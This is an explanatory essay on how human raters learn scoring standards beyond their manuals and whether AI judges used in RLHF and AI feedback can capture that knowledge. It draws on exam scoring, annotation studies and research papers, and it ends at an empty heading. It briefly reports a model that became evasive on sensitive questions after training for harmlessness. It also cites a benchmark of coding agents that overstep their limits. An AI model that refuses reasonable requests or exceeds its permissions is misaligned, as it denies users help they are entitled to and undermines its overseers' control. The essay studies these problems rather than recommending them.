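# Unwritten rater training and AI judges: what human annotators learn beyond the manual, and whether prompts, examples or fine-tuning can pass it on

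## How human ratings and AI judges train language models

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. Its developers then train it further to give useful and safe answers, which requires a way to measure how good an answer is. A computer can often check answers in mathematics and programming. For advice, summaries or refusals, there is usually nothing to check against, so developers have relied on raters, people who score, label or compare texts by a set standard.

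Raters work from a manual, the written instructions that set out the standard, and often from a rubric, a short list of criteria or score levels. Many projects add rater training, which is everything that teaches raters the standard after they have read the manual, such as practice on scored items, group sessions, rulings on hard cases and corrections from reviewers. Exam boards, employers and researchers who label text do much the same. Increasingly, the raters' work is done by an AI judge, a language model prompted to score or compare outputs. It usually gets all or part of the manual but none of the rater training.

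### From ratings to a reward

The classic way to train a model on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. Researchers first tried human feedback of this kind on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3, which continued text but did not reliably follow instructions, and called the result InstructGPT.

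About 40 contractors did the rating. They wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, and then they ranked outputs from best to worst, between four and nine for each prompt. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairwise choices and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,000 prompts gave a far larger number of comparisons. On these the team trained a reward model, a language model altered so that it returns a single number instead of text. Write r(x, y) for the number it gives to output y on prompt x. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

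−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where y₁ is the output the rater preferred, y₂ is the other one, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The σ term is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater prefers y₁. If the two outputs score the same, it is 0.5. If the preferred one is ahead by 2, it is about 0.88. Training therefore pushes the scores apart in the direction the raters chose. In the last step the language model answers further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. No rater has to look at these answers.

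The reward model learns from prompts, outputs and raters' choices, not from the manual, so anything that shapes those choices can affect it, whether or not somebody wrote it down. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models trained on some raters' choices could predict those of others. They divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters they had learned from and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out, while the raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues describe the outcome of training as alignment to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their raters and themselves.

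A trained model can reflect its raters' instructions quite literally. The AI company Anthropic once asked raters to pick the more harmless of two answers. A flat refusal is about as harmless as an answer can be, and the trained model became evasive on sensitive questions. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) say they think the instruction was a likely cause. In their own tests, they told raters to prefer the answer that engaged with the question when both were equally harmless.

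### A judge in the raters' place

In Constitutional AI, the same team replaced human raters with a language model for comparisons about harm. The team wrote a list of 16 principles, the constitution, and drew one at random for each comparison. The judge's prompt contains a few worked cases, known as few-shot examples, followed by a conversation, the principle, and two candidate answers labelled A and B. Under one principle, the judge picks the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The probabilities that the judge assigns to the letters A and B become the label. This produced 182,831 comparisons about harm. The team trained one reward model on these and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, then followed the same procedure as in RLHF. A training signal from an AI judge instead of human raters is called AI feedback.

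Part of the appeal of a constitution was that people can read it, whereas nobody can work out the standard behind tens of thousands of labels. But switching to AI judges also changed how the standard reaches the model. Human choices reflect everything the raters have learned. An AI judge has only its prompt and whatever it absorbed in its own earlier training. Bai and colleagues concede that they chose the text of their constitution "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way".

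Developers have since used AI judges for much more than harmlessness. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a position paper sceptical of the practice, lists three uses: evaluating models, improving them and producing data. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model whose developers dropped the conventional reward model. For tasks where answers are hard to check, the model being trained also acts as the judge, guided by rubrics, and the developers needed only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". Rubrics are common when judges supply the reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a judge can assess each criterion separately and a formula then combines the results into one reward.

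Constitutions have also changed. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. Its model Claude uses the document to construct training data, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic argues that rules without reasons can go wrong in situations nobody anticipated. Exam boards and annotation projects have the same problem with their manuals, and rater training is one way they address it.

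### How a manual becomes a prompt

Suppose a company pays raters to score a chatbot's answers to questions about household repairs. A passage from its manual (invented here) might run:

> Score each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. A 5 solves the user's problem in clear language. Take off a point for padding. An answer that refuses a reasonable request cannot score above 2. Compare your score with the examples in Appendix C. If you cannot decide, ask your team lead. Otherwise use your best judgment.

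An engineer who wants a judge to take over would probably write something like this:

> You are an expert evaluator. Score the answer below from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. A 5 solves the user's problem in clear language. Take off a point for padding. An answer that refuses a reasonable request cannot score above 2. Reply with the score only.

The engineer has copied the scale and its rules word for word, but left out Appendix C because it was long and references to the team lead because the judge has nobody to ask. The engineer also cut "Use your best judgment", although in the manual it referred to the judgment of people who had a week of practice.

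Some of the raters' preparation was never written down, so there is no text to copy. In the second week, say, a rater asked whether a warning to switch off the electricity is padding, and the lead answered that safety warnings never are. Another rater gave a 2 to an answer that declined to explain work on a gas pipe and told the user how to find a qualified engineer. The group discussed it and settled on 4. Nobody changed the manual, so the raters now follow two unwritten conventions, meaning rules that trained raters follow and the manual does not state. A capable judge might well guess the one about safety warnings from general knowledge, but it would have more trouble with the gas pipe because the written rule supports a lower score.

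OpenAI's actual process had the same elements. Ouyang and colleagues screened applicants by comparing their labels with the researchers' own, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. They ran an onboarding process, answered questions in a shared chat room and revised the instructions when they were confusing. Their manual for the final evaluations defines helpful, truthful and harmless in detail, with examples and a procedure for trade-offs, but still ends with advice to use "your best judgment". Pasting that manual into a prompt would pass on only those chat-room answers that the researchers had added to it.

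AI judges often don't get even the written instructions that the human raters had. SummEval is a widely used set of human-rated summaries, and Chehbouni and colleagues compared its instructions on fluency with those in three papers that used AI judges on it. The original raters had a definition (the quality of individual sentences), a scale from 1 to 5, and five summaries to assess side by side. One judge prompt repeated the definition but used "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder, to mean a lack of fluency. In the second paper, the researchers used their own definition and a three-point scale. In the third, they only asked the judge which summary was more fluent. None of the judges saw five summaries together. If such a judge disagrees with the SummEval raters, the reason may simply be that it had a different task.

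### Agreement and correctness

To find out whether the missing preparation matters, researchers compare the verdicts of judges and raters. The obvious measure is the share of items on which two of them give the same verdict, but it overstates agreement because some verdicts match by chance. Suppose two raters each call 80% of items acceptable and agree on 80% of items. If they had assigned verdicts at random in those proportions, both would have said "acceptable" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and "unacceptable" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, for a total agreement of 68%.

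An agreement statistic corrects for this. The usual one for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375, so the raters achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

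When one label dominates, kappa can be near zero even if raters agree on almost every item, so a low kappa on a rare label is weak evidence that a judge is bad. If two raters each flag 2 items in 100, and not the same ones, they agree on 96% of items but their kappa is −0.02. A similar pattern appeared in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits. The judge Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human labels on violations in reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two kinds of violation that hardly ever occurred.

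*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha works with any number of raters and with missing scores, and it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

The correction can be large. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that human raters had a raw agreement of 82.7% but an alpha of only 0.478, far below the 0.8 that researchers commonly ask for. The best of the four judges, Qwen 3, had an alpha of 0.426 with the humans, which is low but close to the humans' alpha with each other.

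Judges can agree with each other without agreeing with human raters, and a verdict can be wrong by the standard being applied even when judges and raters agree on it. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, cut half of the user's last message from medical conversations and had four judges decide whether chatbots responded with suitable caution. The judges agreed moderately well, with a Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's for more than two raters) of 0.65. But judges can share a mistake, as Afrasyab notes, and a panel of them will then repeat it. On 50 answers that clinicians also rated blind, the judges approved between 66% and 84%, while the two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. The judges were therefore more lenient than the stricter clinician, but the other clinician's rate was within their range, and the study cannot show which clinician was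 right.

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in law. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, three AI judges and three senior law students scored a model's reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The AI judges were consistent with one another, but their scores aligned only weakly with the students'. Raina and colleagues conclude that the AI judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people. That conclusion treats the students' scores as the standard. There is good reason to trust the students, who had extensive training in the court's case law and worked under an expert's supervision, but their scores could still be wrong.

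Higher agreement among raters does not prove that they were better prepared. Ouyang and colleagues hired one group of raters through a screening test and a second group without it. The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and the unscreened raters 77.3%.

To assess correctness, researchers mostly use a gold label, the answer they treat as correct for an item. Experts set it, or a senior rater or panel decides when raters disagree, which is called adjudication. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLJ Cards* that developers typically validate judges by correlating their scores with one chosen reference, and that this covers only one aspect of validity. For example, the household-repair company's gold label for the gas-pipe answer would be a 4, so a judge that followed the written manual to the letter and gave it a 2 would count as wrong. Whether the judge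 is wrong depends on whether the group's ruling clarified what the standard already meant or quietly replaced it.

If a capable model reaches most such rulings unaided, or if training mainly teaches raters one another's habits, then a judge given only the manual misses little of value. But if the rulings contain much of the standard, a model trained on that judge's scores will learn a different standard from the one its developers think they set. What do trained raters know that the prompt leaves out, and does it matter?

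## What raters learn after reading the manual

Exam scoring in the United States is the best-documented case of rater training, because testing organisations publish their procedures and sometimes let outsiders watch. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) runs the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test of American schoolchildren, and reports that 128 raters scored the test's mathematics questions in 2022. The testing organisation ETS has also published guidelines and studies, including some on the GRE, a graduate admissions exam. The liveliest account is *Report on the Scoring of the FCAT Writing Assessment* (Geisinger, Römhild and Chin, 2012), an audit of Florida's school writing test. The audit team sat through three days of rater training at each of three sites and wrote down what raters asked and what trainers told them.

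An invented example shows what each stage adds. A user of the household-repair chatbot writes that the kitchen tap drips. The chatbot remarks that dripping taps are maddening, then gives clear steps for replacing the rubber washer. The answer has two faults that are easy to miss. The chatbot never asks which kind of tap the user has, though many modern taps have no rubber washer, and its steps have the user unscrew the valve before shutting off the water. To a new rater who has read only the manual, the answer seems to solve the problem. She takes off a point for padding because of the remark about maddening taps and gives the answer a 4.

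### Anchor examples

NAEP teams learn one question at a time. According to NCES's *Training Packets*, each rater gets the question, its scoring guide (the manual for that question), a set of anchor papers, and more papers for practice and for a qualifying test. Anchor papers are anchor examples, items with an agreed score that show raters what that score means. The trainer reads aloud the question and then the description of each score level, and then goes through the anchor papers with the group.

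Anchor essays help most at the edges of score levels, where written descriptions are vague. Florida gave its fourth-grade raters 18 anchor essays, three for each score from 1 to 6, with notes explaining the scores. Each set of three had one essay that was weak for its score, one that was typical and one that was strong, so raters could see the range of quality a score covered. Trainers advised raters to compare essays with the anchors more than with the rubric, and the raters seem to have followed this advice. A month later, an observer found most of them still going back to their anchors, which they had covered with notes and highlighting.

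The repair company has an anchor example that scores 5 and opens with a friendly remark. According to the note beside it, a short pleasantry is fine, and padding means text the user has to read through to reach the answer. The new rater now gives the tap answer a 5.

A judge and a group of raters can agree on which answers are good and still disagree on where one score ends and the next begins. For *GANDR* (2026), a paper on checking AI-written legal answers, two raters and an AI judge scored 120 answers from 1 to 5. The raters agreed almost perfectly with each other, with a kappa of 0.979, weighted to count large disagreements more heavily. They also mostly agreed with the judge on the answers it scored 1 or 5, but they gave a 5 to every answer it scored 4. This changed no pass-or-fail decisions, but it could matter more in training, where developers may want the reward to separate a good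 answer from an excellent one.

New anchors can change the scoring standard even when the rubric stays the same, as happened in Florida in 2012. The Florida Department of Education's *2013 FCAT 2.0 Writing Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the rubrics had always covered grammar and spelling, but raters used to score these leniently. The department kept the rubrics but asked for stricter scoring of grammar, spelling and supporting detail, and had a committee choose new anchors to match. Its *2011 FCAT Writing Anchor Sets* warned schools against training staff with the old ones. Ujifusa (2012), in *Florida Writing Tests Set Off Alarms; State Board Sets New Cut Score*, reported that the share of fourth-graders who passed fell from 81% to 27%. The state board quickly lowered the passing score from 4 to 3.

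Geisinger and colleagues think raters learned the stricter standard from the new anchors and practice essays and applied it faithfully, though they call this an educated guess. Two raters also now scored each essay instead of one, and the state averaged their scores, so an essay with a 3 and a 4 got 3.5 and failed. That change cannot explain most of the drop, because by the auditors' figures only 48% of fourth-graders would have passed even if 3.5 had been enough.

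The department had announced the stricter expectations to schools, but they were not in the rubrics. An engineer who had built a judge from the rubrics alone would have had no reason to change its prompt between 2011 and 2012.

### Practice and the rulings that come out of it

After the anchors, NAEP raters score one or two practice sets on their own, usually of 10 to 12 papers each. The harder papers tend to be in the second set. According to NCES, the trainer then tallies how many raters gave each score, may ask one of them to explain, announces the correct score and discusses the paper with the group. A calibration session is one in which raters score the same items, compare scores and settle differences.

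Training is partly meant to rid raters of old habits. *Guidelines for Constructed-Response and Other Performance Assessments* (Baldwin, Fowles and Livingston, 2005), an ETS handbook, warns that raters often arrive with their own ideas of a good response, which sometimes conflict with the scoring criteria. An AI judge also has preferences from its earlier training, and it gets no feedback on them if its prompt contains only the manual.

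The rubric left many questions open for raters in Florida. Fourth-graders had to write a story about a camel ride, and raters asked how much of the story had to be about the camel, whether it could be fantasy, and whether the rubric's four elements (focus, organisation, support and conventions) counted equally. The trainers replied that a mention of the camel was enough, because the topic was only there to get students writing, and that fantasy was fine, including talking or flying camels. The trainers told raters to weigh the four elements together, as equally as they could. They also said that one or two beautiful sentences should not raise a score much, and that raters should not be distracted by well-written dialogue that didn't move the story along.

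A sensible reader or a capable model could guess some of this. The ruling about the camel is harder to guess, because a judge that scores responses to a set topic could reasonably mark down a story that mentions the topic once and then moves on to something else.

At the tenth-grade site, trainers also handed out a list of labels for supporting detail (bare, extended, layered and elaborated), so raters and trainers could use the same words to discuss why an essay had its score. Some raters still found this too loose and asked for precise decision rules, or for numbers to define phrases such as "ample support" and "tight control". The trainers clarified what they could, but insisted that no single feature decided a score and kept referring raters back to the closest anchor paper.

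The scores themselves were not open to debate. "The score will not change no matter what you say," a state official told the fourth-grade raters. They could ask why an essay had received its score, but trainers discouraged them from arguing for a different one. (Some critics of rater training complain that it only makes raters agree.)

Some of these rulings are written down. NCES has trainers and supervisors keep notes on every scoring decision they make in training, and trainers record decisions on flip charts and wall charts. They often refine the scoring guide during pilot scoring, but much less often once live scoring begins. NCES's *Archiving Scoring Materials* describes how staff later archive the revised guides and papers for the next assessment. A trainer's spoken ruling can therefore stay on a wall chart for weeks before it is added to the guide. If an engineer copies the guide into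 a prompt before then, the AI judge won't have that ruling.

In the repair company's practice session, the raters discuss an answer about changing a light bulb. The team lead gives it a 4 because it assumes a screw fitting and the user may have another kind. The new rater notices that the tap answer makes a similar assumption about the washer, and she lowers its score from 5 to 4. She also gave it a 4 on her first day, but for a different reason, so comparing only those two scores would suggest that she had learned nothing. Her scores would differ for an answer with a friendly opening and no hidden assumption, which she would once have given a 4 and would now give a 5.

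### The qualifying test

Before live scoring, raters usually have to pass a test. NCES's *Qualifying Sets* describes two sets of 10 to 12 papers, which NAEP uses for long answers and some of the more complex short ones. Raters must match the official score exactly on 90% of papers for a two-point question, 80% for a three-point question and 70% for questions worth more. A rater who fails may get more training or a probationary period, or may have to leave the team. The pass mark varies a lot between programmes. In an example from Baldwin and colleagues that uses a six-point scale, a rater passes with only 25 exact matches out of 50, as long as no more than two scores are off by more than a point.

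Many candidates fail to qualify as raters even after training. In Florida, they had to average 70% exact agreement across two sets of essays, with at least 60% on each. At the site for eighth-grade essays, only 116 of the first 249 candidates qualified, though they had read the rubric, studied the anchors and trained on 50 practice essays. Almost 80% had qualified the previous year. Geisinger and colleagues could not say why the rate fell, but they suspected that fewer experienced raters had applied.

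A qualifying test teaches little by itself. It identifies raters who still do not score to the standard after training. It would be easy to give an AI judge the same test, with the same pass mark, because the test requires only a set of items that experts have scored.

The repair company's test includes an answer about a running toilet that assumes one type of flush valve. The new rater gives it a 4, matches the official score and qualifies. Her score for the tap answer stays at 4.

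### Corrections during live scoring

Once scoring starts, supervisors re-score part of each rater's work. NCES's *Backreading* sets a target of at least 5% a day, and supervisors start with raters who struggled in training. If several raters make the same mistake, the supervisor should stop the scoring and retrain the group with examples of student work. At ETS, a wrong score leads to a conversation between the rater and the scoring leader about how to apply the rubric (McClellan, 2010, *Constructed-Response Scoring*). Halfway through its scoring, Florida added one-on-one sessions in which a rater scored essays with a supervisor and got immediate feedback. People at the sites told the auditors that this was the most helpful measure they tried.

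Reviewer feedback can correct mistakes that group training misses, because it starts from what one rater did. A supervisor re-scores the tap answer as a 2 and points out that a user who follows the steps in order will unscrew the valve with the water still on. The rater had checked that each step was correct but had not imagined carrying them out one after another. She has learned to read instructions differently without being given a new rule, and will probably catch similar mistakes in answers about radiators and washing machines.

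A second rater has given the same answer a 4. When two scores are too far apart, the item goes to adjudication, which Baldwin and colleagues recommend assigning to the most experienced and reliable raters. The company's senior rater settles on 3 because the mistake would soak the kitchen but is unlikely to hurt anyone, and the company reserves 2 for answers that endanger the user or leave the problem unsolved. The manual doesn't mention this distinction. The gold label for the tap answer is now 3, and an AI judge would have to know or guess the distinction to give that score for the right reason.

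Testing programmes also hide items with known scores in the raters' ordinary work. In Florida, about one essay in seven was a hidden item. Raters matched the official score on 75% to 79% of these essays, depending on the grade. On ordinary essays, two raters gave the same score only 56% to 60% of the time. The choice of essays may partly explain the gap, since McClellan notes that experts pick hidden items that are clear examples of a score, which leaves out borderline cases. An AI judge that does well on a gold set of clear cases may likewise do much worse on borderline answers.

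### Rater drift and recalibration

Even good raters can gradually change how they apply an unchanged standard, which is called rater drift. One likely source is the order in which they see responses. Baldwin and colleagues warn that raters tend to compare a response with the ones just before it, so they may score it too low after several very good ones and too high after several poor ones.

NAEP tries to catch drift early. NCES's *Calibration* describes sets of about 10 to 20 papers that everyone scores after a sustained break, which can be as short as lunch. The trainer looks at the results and, if necessary, goes over the standard again. A trainer can also use a calibration set to address a problem that supervisors found in re-scoring.

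ETS raters must pass a calibration test at the start of every shift before they can score, according to McClellan. Those who fail are retrained and can try once more, but a second failure bars them from scoring for that day's shift. The *TOEIC Compendium* describes a similar rule for ETS's workplace English test, whose raters take a calibration test each time they log in.

Experienced raters may not need daily calibration tests. In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019), 46 experienced GRE raters scored up to 630 essays each. The effect of calibrating on the first day lasted through at least three days of scoring, and Wendler and colleagues conclude that less frequent calibration is unlikely to make GRE scores less accurate. The mix of scores in the study did not necessarily match real GRE scoring, and the study included no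 beginners, who may well need more reminders.

At the repair company, the chatbot often gets steps in the wrong order. After a month of seeing this mistake, the rater starts to find it normal and would again give the tap answer a 4. A calibration set that contains a similar answer with an official score of 3 reminds her to apply a ruling she already knew but had stopped using.

An AI judge with a fixed model and prompt does not get used to bad answers over a month, so it needs this part of the training less. But sometimes the standard should change. McClellan mentions exam questions on whether Pluto is a planet, where an answer that used to be right became wrong. Trainers can tell raters about such a change at the start of a shift, but somebody has to remember to edit an AI judge's prompt.

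### When raters help to write the standard

Exam raters learn a standard that a committee has already set, but in corpus annotation, where researchers have people label a collection of texts, the raters often help set it. Several raters label a pilot batch independently, the team measures how often they disagree, and everyone meets to work out why. Somebody updates the manual, and the team repeats the process until agreement is good enough. A tie-breaker settles any remaining disagreements. People who join later label a trial batch first, so the team can check that they apply the manual the way everyone else does.

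Researchers now build gold labels for AI judges in much the same way, and a small study of AI agents shows that agreement between raters can depend on the meetings. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two raters practised on one episode of an agent at work, then independently answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 120 others. On one question they agreed only 65% of the time. The research plan allowed for one meeting about the criteria, which produced a new version of the manual, and agreement rose to 74% in the next round. However, both raters answered "yes" so often that chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement, and their kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.31.

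The raters then resolved the remaining 80 disagreements in an adjudication meeting. These came from 62 episodes, more than half of those in the study. In each case, two raters had read the same manual and discussed it but still reached opposite conclusions. The gold labels therefore include many decisions that the manual alone had not settled for the raters.

The results of *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, are more encouraging about manuals. Experts revised a manual that included anchor examples, and two raters labelled pilot batches, refining the manual after each one until their agreement was stable. Their agreement on the two main scores was 0.75 and 0.71 (weighted kappa). Two additional raters then labelled 30 episodes with the finished manual, and the reported agreement was 0.90 and 0.78. Thirty episodes is a small sample, but nothing here suggests that missing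 the earlier discussions hurt the later raters. A team that writes its rulings into the manual as it goes may leave less unwritten knowledge for an AI judge to miss.

Discussion cannot resolve some disagreements, because experts hold different views about the subject itself. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) calls this "reasonable pluralism". In the paper's method, a larger group of experts decides such cases under the same guidelines. This produces a usable gold label, but a different group might have decided differently. A rater who hears about the decision learns how this group settled the case, which an AI judge could not have worked out from the guidelines alone.

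### What AI laboratories have published

One of the fullest accounts from an AI laboratory, though now old, is OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which describes training a model on people's choices between summaries. The researchers gave raters detailed instructions, shared a chat room with them, sent them regular feedback and monitored how often the raters agreed with them. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so by that measure the raters had learned the standard about as well as the people who set it.

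The papers on this project and on InstructGPT describe how raters learned the standard, but do not list the rulings they received. The Florida audit records that a single mention of the camel was enough. Outsiders know that InstructGPT's raters could ask the researchers about a hard case, but usually cannot look up the reply.

Laboratories have generally published even less about the raters behind more recent models. A technical report may give the number of raters or their professions but leave out how they practised, how many failed a qualifying test or who settled their disagreements. No current chatbot seems to have a public equivalent of the Florida audit, in which independent observers were in the room while raters learned to score.

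Training matters less when developers want the raters' own professional opinion. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) compared their model for legal, tax and news work with its competitors. Thirty-five attorney editors wrote 3,035 tasks of the kind they would give a language model, then chose between two anonymous answers to each. They also answered short questions, such as whether they would use the response, which a lawyer can do without a calibration session. A laboratory that wants thousands of raters to apply one policy, for example on dangerous requests, needs more training because its position is closer to Florida's.

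In September 2025, Varsha Bansal reported in *WIRED* on the contractors who rate answers from Google's AI products. Internal documents suggested that their employer, GlobalLogic, was using the raters to train a system to rate answers automatically. Like a reward model, such a system could learn unwritten rulings from the raters' scores.

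## Kinds of unwritten knowledge, and the argument that judges miss them

The Florida trainers could state their ruling about the camel in one sentence, but not the difference between an essay that scores 3 and one that scores 4. When raters asked them to define that difference, they sent the raters back to the anchor papers. Neither the ruling nor the difference was in the rubric, but teaching an AI judge the ruling would be a quite different task from teaching it the difference.

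### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have but do not, or cannot, state. The idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick out a friend in a crowd but could not describe the friend's face well enough for a stranger to do the same.

Polanyi's remark leaves open why people cannot tell all they know. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, distinguishes three cases. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason"; someone is keeping a secret, or doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like the ability to ride a bicycle, and scientists could in principle describe how it works. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and Collins thinks nobody can make it explicit "as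 far as we can foresee". In one of his examples, machines can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable.

All of these kinds of knowledge feel the same to a learner. Collins began his career by studying how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, which they had to learn from people who had already built one. He later concluded that much of what they learned was relational, meaning that somebody could have written it down. The same may be true of raters. Their need for a week with a team lead does not prove that the team lead's knowledge is hard to put into words.

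Scoring text involves the body very little, but it does involve judgments of tolerance like the baker's, such as how much padding is too much. Collins denies that machines have any knowledge, because they do not share people's social life. He wrote that before AI judges existed, and he allowed that someone might one day explain the social part. A company that replaces its raters needs a judge that gives the verdicts trained raters would give, whether or not the judge has knowledge in Collins's sense.

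### Unrecorded rules and distinctions shown by cases

It helps to sort unwritten knowledge by what it would take to pass it on. Rater training may convey rules that could have been written down but weren't, and distinctions that people can show with cases but struggle to state. It may also convey criteria that form only while people are judging, and the group's current rulings, which keep changing.

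One sentence in the prompt would probably pass on the repair company's unrecorded rule that safety warnings are never padding. The gas-pipe ruling is harder to pass on. Suppose the engineer adds the rule "An answer that declines to help and refers the user to a professional scores 4." The judge then gives a 4 to an answer that won't explain how to bleed a radiator and recommends a plumber. Trained raters would give it a 2, because almost anyone can bleed a radiator. The rule needed a condition about danger, but nobody mentioned one because everybody was thinking about gas. Collins calls this "mismatched saliences". The engineer has passed the rule on only if the judge agrees with trained raters about referrals the group never discussed, for both dangerous and easy jobs.

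Corpus annotation has many unwritten rules, such as which adjectives count as part of a disease's name. When new annotators do not match the gold labels, the team can retrain them, but according to *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), it is better to refine the guidelines. That advice makes sense only if much of what new annotators lack can be written down.

People use examples to show the boundary between a 3 and a 4. A trained rater may correctly score one essay that has a clear structure but thin detail, and another that has vivid detail but wanders, and be able to explain the scores only by saying that each essay is closer to one anchor paper than to another. An AI judge doesn't need a better explanation either. It can make the distinction if it scores new borderline essays the way trained raters do. Clear cases are too easy for this test, and the anchor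 papers would only test the judge's memory.

A judge's scores can correlate highly with human scores and still be too harsh or too lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes two models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores, but one was much harsher, and their scores for the same essay differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. Comparing a judge's scores with human scores on 30 to 100 anchor essays removed most of the error that calibration can remove. So part of the boundary between a 3 and a 4 is a matter of strictness, which a few dozen scored essays can convey. But making a judge stricter or more lenient across the board does not change which of two essays it scores higher, so it would not help if the judge scored the tidy, thin essay above the one trained raters preferred.

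Examples also leave a lot to guesswork. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagines a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy has to work out whether it matters which hand he uses, or whether the hat must go under the seat. He can do this because he has some idea of what adults care about. Florida reduced the guesswork for its raters by giving them three anchor papers per score. An AI judge with only one example per score would have to guess more.

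### Criteria that form while people judge

People form some criteria only after they start grading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this finding from a test of EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The tool uses GPT-4 to suggest criteria, which the user edits. The user then gives a thumbs up or down to a sample of outputs while EvalGen generates several versions of each check, some as code and some as prompts for an AI judge. EvalGen keeps the versions that best match the user's grades.

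Nine industry practitioners used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. They worked with 100 tweets, from each of which GPT-3.5 had tried to extract up to three well-known people or things. They kept changing their standard as they graded. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, meaning that people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them work out their criteria.

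The drift took two forms. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for instance, at first rejected any output in which an extracted item was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," another participant said. One of the two who had relaxed the rule admitted to giving bad grades to outputs that seemed fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

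These two participants may have learned that their first rule was too strict. They may also have got used to sloppy outputs, which an exam board would call rater drift and correct by recalibrating them. The study cannot separate these explanations. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, and compare the situation to a court, which keeps meeting new cases. But their participants were inventing a standard for an unfamiliar task in under an hour, while exam raters receive one from a committee that has already done this work. Criteria drift therefore probably affects the people who write a manual more than the raters who join later.

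Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. Five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay users wrote criteria for answers to nutrition or algebra questions, first from the question alone and then again after reading three AI-written answers. Their criteria also drifted. For example, one dietitian read an answer that recommended the paleo diet, then added that answers should not include it. But the experts had put much of their professional knowledge into the first round, including exact limits for added sugar in breakfast cereal, and their later additions leaned more towards format and readability.

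Many of the new criteria described something already in the answers. When one answer opened with a clear verdict on a food, for example, a dietitian added that answers should do so. The participants may have discovered what they cared about, but Szymanski and colleagues also raise the possibility that they "overfitted", tailoring their criteria to the three answers in front of them. Criteria tailored in this way would hardly be worth passing on to a judge.

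There is also evidence that people's priorities are steadier than their scores. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The two sets of ratings matched only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59 (1 would mean identical ratings). The average rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could easily be chance. But the weight the researchers gave to originality, clarity and other qualities did not change detectably. This looks more like inconsistency than criteria drift, although participants worked with a fixed list of eight qualities and could not add others.

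Zhang and colleagues also fitted an AI evaluator to the first-round ratings and had it choose ideas for the second round. The chosen ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first batch, but the unchanged idea's score rose by more, so the apparent gain disappeared after correcting for that rise. The corrected estimate has a wide margin of error, from −0.77 to +0.45, so a modest gain remains possible.

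To pass on criteria that formed during judging, a developer could give the judge the criteria that raters ended up with and test it on a later batch. The original proper-noun rule would make the judge reject outputs that the participants had come to accept, and the revised rule would correct this. If agreement fell again on the next batch, the raters' criteria were still changing and the judge had an earlier version of them.

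### Rulings that keep changing

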